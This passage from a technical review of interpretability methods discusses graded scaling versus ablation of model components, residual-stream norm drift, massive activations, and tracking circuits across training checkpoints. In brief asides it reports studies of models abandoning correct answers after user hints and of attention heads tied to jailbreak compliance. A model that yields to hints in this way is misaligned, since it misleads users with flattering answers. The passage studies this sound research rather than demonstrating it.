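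Later work found cases of this kind, such as copy suppression by head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small, where removing the prediction the head responds to also removes the suppression. Rushing and Nanda found neurons that counteract an earlier head, and do so less when that head is ablated, although they concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism. A graded intervention can show whether a component has switched on or responds steadily, which a deletion can't.

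### The dose axis

Ahmad and colleagues used a graded intervention of this kind in their true-or-false experiment. In four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they varied the "core", the one or two neurons that accounted for more than half of the verdict, and measured how later units responded. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted.

Let a be the core neuron's activation on the current statement and a′ its activation on the partner statement. Their midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and their difference is Δ = a′ − a. If a researcher sets the neuron to the value v, the dose is

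λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 is the neuron's normal activation, −1 is its activation on the partner statement, and 0 is the midpoint, where the neuron doesn't push the model toward either verdict. Doses below −1 move the activation beyond the partner's value, and the experiment went down to −7.

To measure what a later unit contributes at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues combined two interventions:

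1. They ran the statement with the core at dose λ and recorded the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the correct verdict's tokens minus that of the wrong verdict's.
2. They ran the partner statement with its core at the same dose, which puts it equally far from the midpoint on the other side, and recorded the later unit's activation.
3. They ran the first statement again at dose λ, this time with the later unit set to the recorded activation, and measured the margin again.

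The unit's contribution E is the margin from step 1 minus the margin from step 3. A positive E means the unit supports the correct verdict in the altered model, and a negative E means it opposes that verdict. Because the comparison is made within the altered model, E measures the unit's effect there, whereas a normal run shows only its effect with the core intact.

Within the range from 1 to −1, they describe each unit by a straight line:

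E(λ) = own + γλ

At λ = 0 the core has the same value on both statements, so "own" is the unit's contribution from information that reached it by other routes. The slope γ measures how the unit responds to the core. A "relay" has a positive slope and passes the core's signal on. A "counterweight" has a negative slope, so its contribution rises as the signal weakens.

The researchers chose the later units before running any doses, by looking for weights that promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "fake". Of the 81 units that the core could affect, they counted 68 as following the line. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This ratio may not hold for other units, because these were chosen for their link to truth-related words and not at random.

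Some compensating components oppose the model's answer in a normal run, and deleting the core components only removes that opposition. Others contribute almost nothing at first or already support the answer, then support it more as the core's signal weakens. The attention layer whose contribution grows in the Hydra effect would belong to this second group if its response were graded, but no one has tested that model by scaling the core through intermediate factors.

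### How straight the lines are

The figure of 68 is weaker evidence for straight lines than it sounds, because a unit was counted if its slope was reliably different from zero, regardless of how closely the points followed the line. In a better test, Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to doses of 1, 0 and −1 and then measured the responses at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained between 65% of the variation at these new doses in Mistral and 91% in Llama.

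The new doses lay between the old ones, so any smooth curve would have predicted the responses to them fairly well. Linear interpolation between neighbouring measurements had about a quarter of the straight line's squared error, and a quadratic curve had about a sixth, so the responses bend a little. The experiment is good evidence against a sharp switch in these units, but weaker evidence that their response is exactly proportional to the dose.

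Beyond full inversion, at doses below −1, the line fails. The table gives the contribution of the strongest counterweight in Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over true and false statements, with the value that the fitted line predicts:

| Dose | Measured | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.87 | −2.95 |
| −1 | −0.51 | −0.63 |
| −3 | 3.08 | 1.70 |
| −5 | 4.20 | 4.02 |
| −7 | 4.37 | 6.34 |

The contribution first rises faster than the line predicts and then levels off. A researcher who tested only −5 would think the contribution still followed the line.

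The verdict curve differs between Llama and Gemma. On true statements, each step of two doses lowered Llama's margin by between 2.1 and 2.7. Gemma's margin fell by 2.9 in the first step but by only 0.5 in the last. Ahmad and colleagues link this flattening to compensation, which was much weaker in Llama. But exactly proportional compensation would make the whole curve shallower without bending it, so the flattening must involve some other nonlinearity, such as the growing norm of the residual stream.

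They repeated the experiment on GPT-2 Small, using the name-completion sentences and two layer-9 heads that supply the name. Seven of the ten later heads they tested responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights, including five that earlier researchers had labelled backups. Head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope.

Head 11.10's response was U-shaped: its contribution fell and then rose within the normal range of doses. This head receives much of the core's signal through head 10.7, which was also responding. When the researchers moved head 10.7 along with the core, head 11.10's response became nearly linear, and a straight line explained 97% of the variation, up from 41%. Without this second experiment, the curve could have been mistaken for general damage.

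This work covers one kind of factual judgement and one kind of sentence completion. It doesn't rule out components that are inactive in a normal run and switch on only when others are deleted. But it shows that a component's response to a deletion is not, by itself, evidence that the component was inactive before.

### Why a dose is not a scaling factor

A factor α measures strength relative to an activation of zero, while the dose λ measures it relative to the contrast between two prompts. If λ₀ = 2m/Δ is the dose that zero ablation gives, then scaling by α gives

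λ = α + (1 − α)λ₀

The two scales agree at every factor only if the midpoint m is zero. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint is 4, and scaling has these effects:

| α | Activation on the true statement | Dose | Activation on the false statement | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −6 | −5 | −2 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
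| 1 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Halving the neuron's activation weakens the evidence for "true" on the true statement and strengthens the evidence for "false" on the false one. If the two effects are similar in size, the average margin barely changes, and the curve looks flat even though the neuron controls the verdict. Plotting true and false statements separately would reveal the effect. A negative factor pushes both activations below 2, where both indicate "false", so it doesn't swap the verdicts.

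Deletion is therefore not a neutral dose, and in this example it pushes the true statement past full inversion, where the straight lines fail. Mean ablation comes closer to neutral, since the average dose is about 0 when the reference prompts contain equal numbers of true and false statements. But individual pairs can receive large doses if the neuron barely distinguishes their two statements, and one such dose in Ahmad and colleagues' data reached a magnitude of 5.1. In GPT-2 Small, mean ablation put 8% of prompt pairs outside the normal range for one of the two core heads and 40% for the other. With resample ablation, the dose depends on chance. It is near 1, which changes little, if the replacement comes from a statement of the same kind, and near −1 if it comes from one of the opposite kind.

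The dose scale is limited to matched prompts that differ in exactly one respect, and it covers only the signal that separates them. A plain factor works on any text and includes everything the component writes.

### Weak scaling effects beside a strong deletion effect

If responses are roughly proportional to the change in scale, halving a component should have about half the effect of deleting it. But in the jailbreak experiment in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, deleting the chosen heads had a large effect on compliance, while scaling them by 0.5, 1.5 or 2 had only weak, erratic effects. The large effect is hard to attribute to chance in selecting the heads, because it also appeared on prompts not used to select them.

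The results may conflict less than they seem, because the two studies measured different things. Compliance is all-or-nothing, like the choice between "Warsaw" and "London" in the first table of this section. There, halving the head removed half of its contribution to the lead without changing the answer, and factors above 1 could not change it because they only increased the lead. Ahmad and colleagues measured the margin behind an answer. Their data would look like a threshold too if they had counted only verdicts. In Llama, moving the core from its normal value to full inversion lowered the average margin on true statements from 3.5 to 1.4, which still favours the right verdict. The margin became negative only at the next dose, −3.

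This explanation doesn't account for the inconsistent direction of the changes. Noise in the generated answers and heads that oppose each other could both contribute. The model may also have a real threshold, with later components compensating when half of the signal is missing but not when all of it is.

To separate these explanations, a researcher could scale the heads by 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and plot the logit difference between the first words of a refusal and of a compliant answer. A straight line would mean that the threshold lies in the final choice of answer. A bend between 0 and 0.5 would mean that the threshold lies inside the network, or that deletion disturbs the model in some additional way. The weak effects show that partial scaling is an unreliable way to change compliance through these heads, but without this test they don't show that the heads' influence is all or nothing.

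### What a flat curve is worth

Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, found flat curves when they scaled attention sinks down to deletion. Attention sinks are tokens that receive an unusually large share of a head's attention. Researchers often assume that language models need them, and Wu and Summa tested whether Stable Diffusion 3 does too. This model produces images from text by removing noise in many steps. In the layer where sinks were strongest, the leading token received about 9.5% of the attention on average.

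They multiplied the attention to the sink by a factor η between 0 and 1, by adding log η to its score before the softmax. If the original weight was a, the new weight is

ηa / (1 − a + ηa)

The other weights grow to keep the total at 1, so this intervention redirects attention instead of scaling a component's output. Deleting a sink that holds 9.5% of the attention, for example, increases every other weight by about 10%. In a second series, they left the attention weights alone and replaced the sink's value vector. In both series, an automatic score of how well the image matched its prompt stayed flat, with no change statistically distinguishable from zero even when they removed the sink completely.

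A flat curve is stronger evidence of no effect than a deletion that changes nothing, because deletion tests only the zero point and can miss an effect. For example, a response that rises and then falls can have the same value at scaling factors of 0 and 1. But a flat curve is evidence of no effect only if the intervention worked and the measurement was precise enough. Wu and Summa checked their intervention by confirming that attention to the sink had almost vanished, and that their code left every pixel unchanged when they switched the intervention off.

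They had also set 0.002 as the smallest change in the matching score that would matter in practice. When they removed the leading sink from one layer, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.0017 to 0.0007, so any effect on the average score was probably too small to matter. An interval from −0.02 to 0.02 would also have included zero, but it would not have ruled out effects large enough to matter.

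Even a precise null result applies only to the outcome that was measured. Removing the sinks did not noticeably affect how well the images matched the text, but it did change how they looked. On a scale of visual difference, the altered images were 0.347 from the originals, compared with 0.053 when Wu and Summa masked the same number of random tokens.

Varying η from 1 to 0 covers every degree of weakening for the chosen sink, but it doesn't test the loss of many sinks at once. Masking 10 or more sink tokens lowered a score that predicts human preferences more than random masking did, and the gap was larger with 50 tokens. The text-matching score stayed flat throughout.

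If scaling an attention head in a language model by factors from 0 to 2 barely changed the logit, that would be good evidence against using that head alone to control the behaviour. The head might still contribute to the behaviour, because another component could be offsetting each change. Researchers can test for this by repeating the scaling while holding later components at their normal outputs, or by scaling the suspected backup together with the head.

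## Why one factor is a different intervention at each checkpoint

To find out when a component acquired its role, researchers can scale it by the same factor α at a series of checkpoints and compare the effects. But training changes both the component's output and the residual stream it is added to, so the same α can disturb one checkpoint much more than another.

### Doubling a component early and late in training

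As before, let c be the component's output and r the rest of the stream. Suppose r has length 10 at both checkpoints and c is perpendicular to it, with length 1 early in training and 5 late. Later components normalise the stream before reading it, so they respond mainly to its direction. The scaled stream r + αc makes an angle of arctan(α‖c‖/‖r‖) with r. Doubling c therefore turns the stream by

Early: arctan 0.2 − arctan 0.1 = 11.3° − 5.7° = 5.6°

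Late: arctan 1 − arctan 0.5 = 45° − 26.6° = 18.4°

Other factors show the same gap:

| Factor | Turn, early | Turn, late | Everything else after normalisation, early | Everything else after normalisation, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7° | 26.6° | +0.5% | +12% |
| 0.5 | 2.8° | 12.5° | +0.4% | +8% |
| 2 | 5.6° | 18.4° | −1.5% | −21% |

Suppose doubling the component raises Warsaw's lead over London by 0.3 at the early checkpoint and by 1.0 at the late one. The effect is about 0.05 per degree at both checkpoints, so the component may have grown without changing what it does. The larger increase at the late checkpoint is therefore not enough to conclude that the component learned to recall capitals in between.

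The angle between c and r can also change during training. If c has length 5 and r has length 10, doubling c turns the stream by 10.9° when they are 60° apart and by 30° when they are 120° apart. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured the length of each layer's contribution relative to the stream, and the cosine of the angle between them, in the fully trained Llama 3.1 70B. The cosine changed sharply around the middle of the network. Repeating these measurements at every checkpoint would show how far a fixed factor turns the stream at each one.

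### Why norms drift during training

Multiplying the embedding and every component's output by the same number leaves the logits unchanged, so the training loss does little to stop the stream from growing. Uniform growth wouldn't affect a scaling experiment, because c and r would grow together, so doubling c would still turn the stream by the same angle. The comparison between checkpoints fails when some contributions grow faster than others.

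Normalisation can even lead to longer vectors. If lengthening a vector doesn't change the loss, the gradient has no component along that vector, so a small gradient step moves it at right angles to its current direction, which makes it longer. For example, moving a vector of length 10 at right angles by 1 gives a length of 10.05. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) proves that a gradient step lengthens the stream in this way in one special case, where the model normalises the stream after each addition and its vectors have become identical at every position.

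Weight decay has the opposite effect because it shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. *Learnable Multipliers* (Velikanov, Chahed et al., 2026) describes a balance in which random noise in the gradients expands the weight matrices and weight decay shrinks them. The resulting norm is proportional to √(η/λ), where η is the learning rate (the size of each training step) and λ is the decay strength.

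The size of a component therefore depends partly on training settings. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and cutting it to a quarter would eventually halve the norm at which the two forces balance. If the norm of every matrix halved, the embedding would fall to half, but a head's output would fall to about a quarter because it passes through both the value matrix and the output projection. The head's share of the stream would therefore shrink even if its function stayed the same.

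Velikanov and colleagues gave the weight matrices learnable multipliers so that training could set their scale directly. Late in training, the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers grew at every model width they tested, and the embeddings grew with them. They attribute this to drift in the overall scale of the residual stream. A small amount of weight decay on the multipliers limited the growth. Without it, the activations could grow until training failed. This growth may be weaker in ordinary models, which lack these multipliers, because the balance between gradient noise and weight decay largely fixes the scale of their matrices.

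The logits also grew during training before levelling off. Their size isn't arbitrary, because it determines how confident the model is, but the growth complicates comparisons between checkpoints. If all logits double, a component that accounts for the same fraction of Warsaw's lead has twice the effect on the logit difference. Dividing the effect by the model's lead without the intervention corrects for this, unless an early checkpoint can't yet do the task and has no lead to divide by.

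### Massive activations

Drift can be extreme at a single token. Massive activations are residual stream entries hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical ones, usually at the first token. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, tracked them through training in a 51-million-parameter model and in the Pythia models.

In the small model, nearly all the large channels at this token grew and then shrank during training, including all 98 in layer 2 and 382 of 398 in layer 5. To test the cause, McClendon and colleagues continued training at a constant learning rate from a checkpoint near the peak. The median activation fell by 11% with weight decay but kept rising without it. So a fixed factor can scale a stream that is growing in one part of training and shrinking in another.

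Relative and absolute size can also move in opposite directions. In layer 5, the largest activation peaked near step 20,000 and then fell, but its ratio to the median climbed to about 400 because the median fell faster. Similarly, a component's share of the stream can grow while its output shrinks.

Between steps 16,000 and 143,000 of Pythia-410M's training, the three largest channels grew from 55% to 99% of the first token's squared norm, so the length of the rest of the vector fell from about two-thirds of the total to about a tenth. A component that writes outside those three channels could change the vector's direction noticeably at the earlier step but hardly at all at the later one. At other positions, which mostly lack massive activations, the component's share of the vector might have grown instead. It is therefore worth measuring that share separately at the first token and at the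 position where the model gives its answer.

### Why weight norms are a poor measure of size

A component's size can be tracked through the norms of its weights, which come with every checkpoint and need no prompts, but norms in different layers can separate without any change in what the heads do. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) follows the norms of the query, key, value and output matrices through the training of OPT-125M, a small language model, and interprets their increasing separation between layers as growing specialisation.

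One reason is that in paired matrices, such as queries and keys, one can be scaled up and the other down by the same factor without changing the output. Kim found that this happens to very different degrees in ordinary training. Query and key norms start almost equal in the Pythia models, but in the 410-million-parameter version they come to differ by a factor of up to about 6 in deep layers, while in the 1-billion-parameter version they stay within about 4% of each other. Weight decay doesn't restore the balance, because it shrinks both matrices by the same proportion.

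Common optimisers update the weights of these equivalent versions of a model differently. Adam, for example, adjusts each weight by an amount that depends little on the size of its gradient. If we double the query matrix and halve the key matrix, the next update changes the query matrix by half as much relative to its size, and the key matrix by twice as much. The two versions compute the same function at first, but diverge as training continues. Kim rescaled checkpoints of a 124-million-parameter model much more strongly, which changed the validation loss by less than 0.0001. After another 5,000 training steps, the rescaled models had an average perplexity of 24.6, compared with 20.8 for the originals.

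Multiplying a head's output by a factor avoids this problem as long as the researcher only runs the model. The problem returns if training continues after the edit, or if the researcher uses weight norms to choose controls.

McClendon and colleagues give an example of how such a control can mislead. They doubled the weights that write the largest activation, resumed training, and found that training pulled the activation back towards normal more strongly than it did for a random channel with the same weight norm. Because the random channel had a much smaller activation, this difference did not show that the model regulates its massive activation specially. In a better comparison, they either doubled the largest channel alone or scaled the top 16 together by a smaller factor, so that both changes lengthened the vector equally. Training then removed 73% of the extra length in the first case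 and 71% in the second.

Weights and outputs can change in opposite directions. The largest activation fell by about a fifth while the norm of the weights that write it rose from 10.8 to 11.5.

### Ways to equate the intervention

Instead of fixing the factor, a researcher can fix some measure of its effect on the stream or on the model. The table shows the factors that would match a doubling at the late checkpoint of the earlier example:

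| What stays fixed | Early factor | Late factor | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The factor | 2 | 2 | How much does this checkpoint depend on the component's output? |
| The turn of the stream (18.4°) | 4.5 | 2 | How strongly does the model respond to an equal change of direction? |
| The length of the change (45% of the stream's length) | 5.5 | 2 | How strongly does the model respond to an equally large push? |
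| The disruption of unrelated text | Found by trial | 2 | Does the component affect this behaviour more than general damage would? |

Turning the stream by the same angle at both checkpoints can require extreme factors. Deleting c turns the stream by 26.6° at the late checkpoint but only 5.7° at the early one. Reaching 26.6° at the early checkpoint would require multiplying c by −3.8, so the comparison would be between deleting c late and strongly reversing it early. Matching the smaller angle is safer, which means deleting c at the early checkpoint and multiplying it by 0.76 at the late one. Even then, equal angles don't necessarily have equal effects on the model.

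Fixing the relative length is common in steering. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the length of the added vector as a fraction of the activation's length, much as Wu and colleagues did for their Paris and Tokyo vectors. For a component, the corresponding fraction is |α − 1|‖c‖ / ‖r + c‖, which ignores the angle between c and the stream. In the example, a 45% change turns the stream by 23.1° early but only 18.4° late, because more of the late change lengthens the stream, and normalisation removes that part. Massive activations also inflate the stream's length at the first token, so a fixed fraction of that length can be an enormous change to the rest of the stream.

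Neither measure accounts for how fragile the model is. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, trained small models on between 4 and 128 billion tokens and added random noise to their weights. They set the size of the noise from the spread of the weights before training, so it was the same for every model. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity on general text. Each model had completed its own learning-rate schedule, so differences in the final learning rate don't explain the trend. However, the size of the noise relative to the trained weights may have differed between models.

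An increasing effect of scaling could therefore reflect a general rise in sensitivity. But sensitivity need not rise steadily. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) made the same tiny weight change at two checkpoints and then continued training. The change altered 28 of 200 benchmark answers when made at step 2,000, but none when made at step 4,000.

Adjusting α at each checkpoint so that scaling disrupts unrelated text equally controls for such differences, but it can hide real learning. If the component becomes useful for many tasks, scaling it disrupts unrelated text more, so the researcher has to use a factor closer to 1 at later checkpoints. The measured effect on capitals may then stay constant or even shrink while the component's actual contribution grows. An early model also makes vague predictions about almost any text, so reaching the same disruption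 may take a factor so large that the researcher ends up measuring a broken model.

### Matching one checkpoint to another

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) chose the scaling factor to close a measured gap between two checkpoints. They studied models that abandon a correct answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B". In two model families, Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, a final stage of reinforcement learning made the hints more effective. Certain attention heads, called readers in the paper, also attended more often to the letter of the hinted answer.

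Gupta and colleagues multiplied one checkpoint's attention to the hint by a factor that made its readers attend to that letter as often as the other checkpoint's did. They chose the factor without looking at the answers. When they applied it in six middle layers, the effect of the hint moved 75% to 99% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. In the other sets of layers they tried, no factor closed more than 43% of the gap in attention. They did not treat those sets as a fair comparison, because a weak effect there could simply have been the result of a weak intervention.

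The measure they matched isn't fully independent of the behaviour, because a head may attend to a letter when the model is already about to choose it. Matching the measure also doesn't guarantee that the behaviour will match. When they scaled attention only in the reader heads, those heads' attention changed, but in Tulu the effect of the hint didn't move towards the other checkpoint's level. They also ran a check that needs no scaling factor, replacing each checkpoint's attention patterns in the six middle layers with those the other produced on the same prompt. This moved the effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level.

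### Is a fixed factor still the right choice?

There is a good case for keeping the factor fixed when the researcher wants to know what the component contributes as trained, because its size is part of that contribution. If training makes a head's output five times as long, the model may depend on it more, and correcting for size would remove the growth the researcher wants to measure. A factor of 0 also means the same thing at every checkpoint, since it removes exactly what the component adds. The matched alternatives can require versions of the model that training never produced, such as an early checkpoint with one component at 4.5 times its strength.

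A fixed factor can also test whether a mechanism already works at a given checkpoint. Gupta and colleagues scaled the middle layers' attention to the hint from 0 to 4 times its normal level in the base models, before any assistant training. The hint's effect rose with each increase in one model and with every increase but the last in the other. This shows that those layers already mattered, and the test did not require equating the base models with later checkpoints.

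The effect of a fixed factor is hard to interpret because it combines what the component writes, how much it writes and how sensitive the rest of the model is. If the effect grows across checkpoints, that is good evidence that the model depends more on the component, but not that the component learned a new function, because a larger output or a more sensitive model would also increase the effect.

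Scaling the late component down to its early share helps separate these explanations. In the example, multiplying c by 0.2 at the late checkpoint reduces its length from 5 to 1. Raising the factor from 0.2 to 0.4 then turns the stream by 5.6°, as doubling did at the early checkpoint. If Warsaw's lead rises by about 0.3, as it did then, the component's growth is enough to explain its larger effect. If the lead rises by much more, either the component now writes something more relevant to capitals or later components have learned to use its output better. Copying the early component's output into the late model would not show which, because the two checkpoints may represent the same information in different directions.

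## What ablations across checkpoints found, and how to report them

Deletion means the same thing at every checkpoint, so it is the natural first test to repeat through training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) did this in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, with more than 50,000 attention head ablations across 34 transformers. In every model with more than one layer, they found a short phase early in training when induction heads formed and the model became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. They measured this ability as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th.

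Olsson and colleagues tested whether the heads caused the improvement by deleting heads at each checkpoint while holding the attention patterns at their normal values. Later heads then attended to the same positions as before, although the vectors they read could change. This method misses any effect a head has on where later heads attend. For example, an induction head finds the right place to copy from because an earlier head has marked each position with the token before it. With the patterns fixed, deleting the earlier head doesn't redirect the induction head, so the earlier head looks less important than it is.

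They also checked whether a deletion undid what the model had learned in that phase or just made the model worse. Let b list the changes in loss, token by token, from before the phase to after it, and let a list the changes that an ablation causes. The projection

a · b / ‖b‖

measures how far the ablation moves the model along the path of the phase change. Suppose the phase lowered the loss on one token by 2 and left another token alone, so b = (−2, 0). An ablation that raises the two losses by 1 and 3 gives a projection of −1. It undoes half of the improvement, and the larger damage to the second token doesn't count.

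For small models made only of attention layers, the ablations gave strong evidence that induction heads produce most of in-context learning. For large models, the evidence from Olsson and colleagues was mainly correlational. In both cases, the heads and the ability grew together. Other components hurt performance early in training and help later.

### The same signal can hurt early and help late

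Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, gave Pythia models sentences that mention Mary once and John twice, and that break off before naming the person John gives a drink to. The right answer is Mary, but early in training the models give John, the repeated name, a higher probability. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model ranks the right name above the repeated one on only 31.7% of prompts, although its loss on ordinary text keeps falling. Nine other training runs of the same size had the same dip. At this stage, neither name is the model's top prediction on 98.7% of prompts, and the average probabilities are only 2.4% for the repeated name and 1.2% for the right one.

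Dahiya and Blondin then replaced the residual stream at one word, in layers 3 to 5 of 12. The replacement came either from a prompt with a different name at that word or from random vectors of the same length. The first row gives the normal logit difference between Mary and John, and the other rows give the change in it:

| Word whose stream they replaced | Step 2,000 | End of training |
|---|---|---|
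| None | −0.753 | +3.790 |
| Second "John", from another prompt | +0.953 | −4.123 |
| Second "John", random | +0.920 | −4.126 |
| First "John", random | +2.152 | +2.079 |
| "Mary", random | −3.536 | −9.063 |
| Word after the first "John", random | −0.815 | −4.450 |

Only the second "John" changes sign. Random vectors have nearly the same effect as real ones, so the result comes from destroying the original signal, not from inserting another name.

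Adding the changes to the baseline makes the reversal less surprising. Replacing the stream at the second "John" leaves a logit difference of +0.200 early and −0.333 late, both close to zero. The replacement seems to remove most of the model's information about which name is repeated, so the change is roughly the baseline with its sign reversed. Its size is 127% of the baseline early and 109% late. The model depended heavily on this position both early, when it contributed to the wrong answer, and late, when it contributed to the right one, so the larger change late in training doesn't mean the position became four times as important.

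The early effect was much weaker in OLMo-1B. The early replacement raised the logit difference by only 0.045 from a baseline of −0.220, offsetting about a fifth of the wrong preference. At the end of training, the same replacement lowered the logit difference by 5.137, so the sign of the effect reversed in this model too.

Replacing everything at one word also doesn't show which component causes the harm. Dahiya and Blondin therefore replaced the heads' outputs one at a time on a first set of prompts and kept the heads whose replacement helped the right name. They ranked these on a second set, then fixed the list at 21 of the 144 heads. The main test used new names and sentences. They set each head's output at the last word to its average over prompts without a repeated name. This mean ablation raised the logit difference by 0.804 in the 160-million-parameter model (95% interval 0.529 to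 1.132) and by between 0.180 and 0.381 in three other models.

They compared the 21 heads with 200 control sets from the same layers, matched for the length of their outputs, their attention to the names and several other properties. On a fresh set of prompts, replacing the chosen heads raised the logit difference by 1.09, while replacing the control sets changed it by between −0.02 and +0.06. But in a separately trained model of the same size, the best control set had almost the same effect as the chosen heads (0.316 versus 0.319).

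In a further test, Dahiya and Blondin replaced only the value vectors that the heads read at the first "John" with those from a prompt that had a different name there. John's logit fell by 2.0 and the substituted name's rose by 2.3. This supports the view that the heads copy whatever name they read, which does harm when that name is the repeated one.

### Moving a trained head into an earlier model

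By the end of training, other heads counteract the copying. Dahiya and Blondin looked for the head whose replacement did the most damage to the fully trained model. In the 160-million-parameter model, this was head 9 in layer 8, which attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit. The share of its attention on the second "John" rose from less than 1% at step 2,000 to 85% at step 3,000, when the model was starting to recover.

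That timing is suggestive, but many things change in a thousand steps. So they copied the head's final query, key, value and output weights into the model from the low point and left everything else alone. In the table, the first three columns of numbers are logit differences:

| Model | Low point | With the final head | End of training | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | −0.753 | +0.849 | +3.790 | 35% |
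| Pythia-410M | −0.702 | +1.876 | +3.093 | 68% |
| Pythia-1B | −0.543 | +0.984 | +3.226 | 41% |

One head was enough to reverse the average preference in all three models. This is stronger evidence than a deletion, because the transplanted head could only have this effect if the early model already supplied input it could use and later components could use its output. A failed transplant would have been ambiguous, because the two checkpoints may represent information differently.

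Deleting the head from the finished model makes it look less important than the transplant does. In Pythia-410M, the transplant adds 2.58 to the logit difference at the low point, while replacing the same head at the end of training lowers the difference by 1.76. By then, other components may overlap with the head in function or compensate when it is missing. Without the head, the finished Pythia-1B still gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on 99% of prompts.

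Gupta and colleagues copied weights in the opposite direction, from an earlier model to a later one. They chose six heads that they had linked to giving in to hints, and copied the pretrained model's query and output weights for those heads into a version of Tulu-3-8B that had been through assistant training. On prompts where a related model had given in, the recipient gave in 81% to 82% of the time, compared with 80% before. Copied weights can change this behaviour, since copying the first two feed-forward layers from the trained model into the pretrained one raised the pretrained model's rate from 21% to 57%. The null result therefore means that the difference between the two models does not lie in the six heads' query and output weights, though the heads may still matter to the behaviour.

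### Which heads to follow through training

Dahiya and Blondin chose the copying heads early in training and the suppressing head at the end. Each choice was reasonable, but neither group alone would have explained both the dip and the recovery. The problem is general. Suppose head A adds 2 to Warsaw's lead early in training and nothing later, while head B does the reverse. An ablation study could then report any of these results:

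| How the researcher chooses the head | Early effect | Late effect | Apparent finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end, then traces it back (B) | 0 | 2 | The mechanism appeared during training |
| At the start, then follows it (A) | 2 | 0 | The mechanism disappeared |
| Anew at each checkpoint (A, then B) | 2 | 2 | Nothing changed |

All three sets of measurements are correct. Ablating a head chosen at the last checkpoint can show when that head became important, but not when the model first acquired the ability. Ablating a head chosen at the first checkpoint can show whether an early mechanism survives. Choosing the head again at each checkpoint tracks the function rather than a particular head, so it can't show that any one head gained or lost that function.

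Choosing the head anew at each checkpoint also favours false positives. If none of a checkpoint's 144 heads matters, but measurement error gives each one an apparent effect with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest apparent effect will be about 0.26 on average. A researcher who picks that head and reports its effect on the same prompts will wrongly conclude that it matters. Choosing the head on one half of the prompts and measuring its effect on the other half removes this bias.

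In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) repeated the search for circuits across checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They defined a circuit as the smallest set of connections that preserves at least 80% of performance on a task when activations from an altered prompt replace everything else. Ranking the connections with a gradient-based estimate made the repeated searches practical. On the Mary and John task, individual heads changed during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Heads that turn "11" into "12" also became less active in later checkpoints, without a matching drop in performance on a task that depends on number order.

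Someone following only those heads could have concluded that the model was losing the skill. But the broader finding depends on describing heads by their roles, such as copying a name or suppressing one, and two heads with the same role may differ in other ways. Tigges and colleagues also warn that circuits from early checkpoints, where the model does poorly, are generally not meaningful. If a model can barely perform a task, a circuit that preserves 80% of its performance can barely perform it either.

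Researchers can also choose which heads to test by looking at how they change over training. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how Pythia models separate the meanings of words such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They scored each model by how well the distances between its vectors for a word predicted people's judgments of how related the meanings were. Then they looked for heads whose attention from "lamb" to the word before it rose along with the score. In the 14-million-parameter model, they found two such heads in layer 3.

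Two quantities that both rise early in training will correlate whether or not one causes the other, so Rivière and Trott disabled the heads at every checkpoint. They set the query and key weights to zero or back to their step 1 values, which changes where the heads attend but doesn't remove their outputs.

Zeroing the weights of the chosen heads lowered the score by about 0.03 more than zeroing those of two other heads in the same layer. That is a large drop for a model whose final score was 0.15. In the 410-million-parameter model, the extra drop averaged about 0.001 across layers and was zero in the layer that did best on the task. The larger model has 16 times as many heads, so other heads may perform the same function.

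In the small model, one of the two heads mattered more early in training and the other mattered more later, which Rivière and Trott call "passing the baton". The later head also had the strongest attention to the relevant word at the end of training. A study that picked the head with the strongest final attention and traced it back through training would have missed the earlier one.

The rule for choosing a head made the most difference in a comparison by Gupta and colleagues, who measured attention there and didn't ablate anything. At each of 15 checkpoints from five models, they took the head that attended most to the hint and compared its attention to the hinted letter with how often the model gave in to the hint. The correlation was 0.96, but it was −0.47 over 10 checkpoints when they chose the head in the pretrained model and kept that choice across checkpoints.

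Neither number is very reliable by itself. The first mostly reflects the gap between pretrained models and those with further training, and it falls to 0.58 among the ten further-trained checkpoints. The second is based on ten points, too few to distinguish it from zero. Still, reporting only the first would have given readers a very different impression from reporting only the second.

Researchers also make choices when they discard heads. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) identified the checkpoint where a Pythia model first answered a prompt correctly. They patched its attention patterns into the previous checkpoint, one head at a time. Patching the 16 most effective heads together recovered much of the increase in the correct answer's probability.

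At early checkpoints, many of the most effective heads were starting to treat the first token as an attention sink. Baherwani and colleagues dropped any head whose attention to the first token rose between the two checkpoints at every position. A simpler filter, which removed heads that already attended most to the first token, had missed heads that were still becoming sinks.

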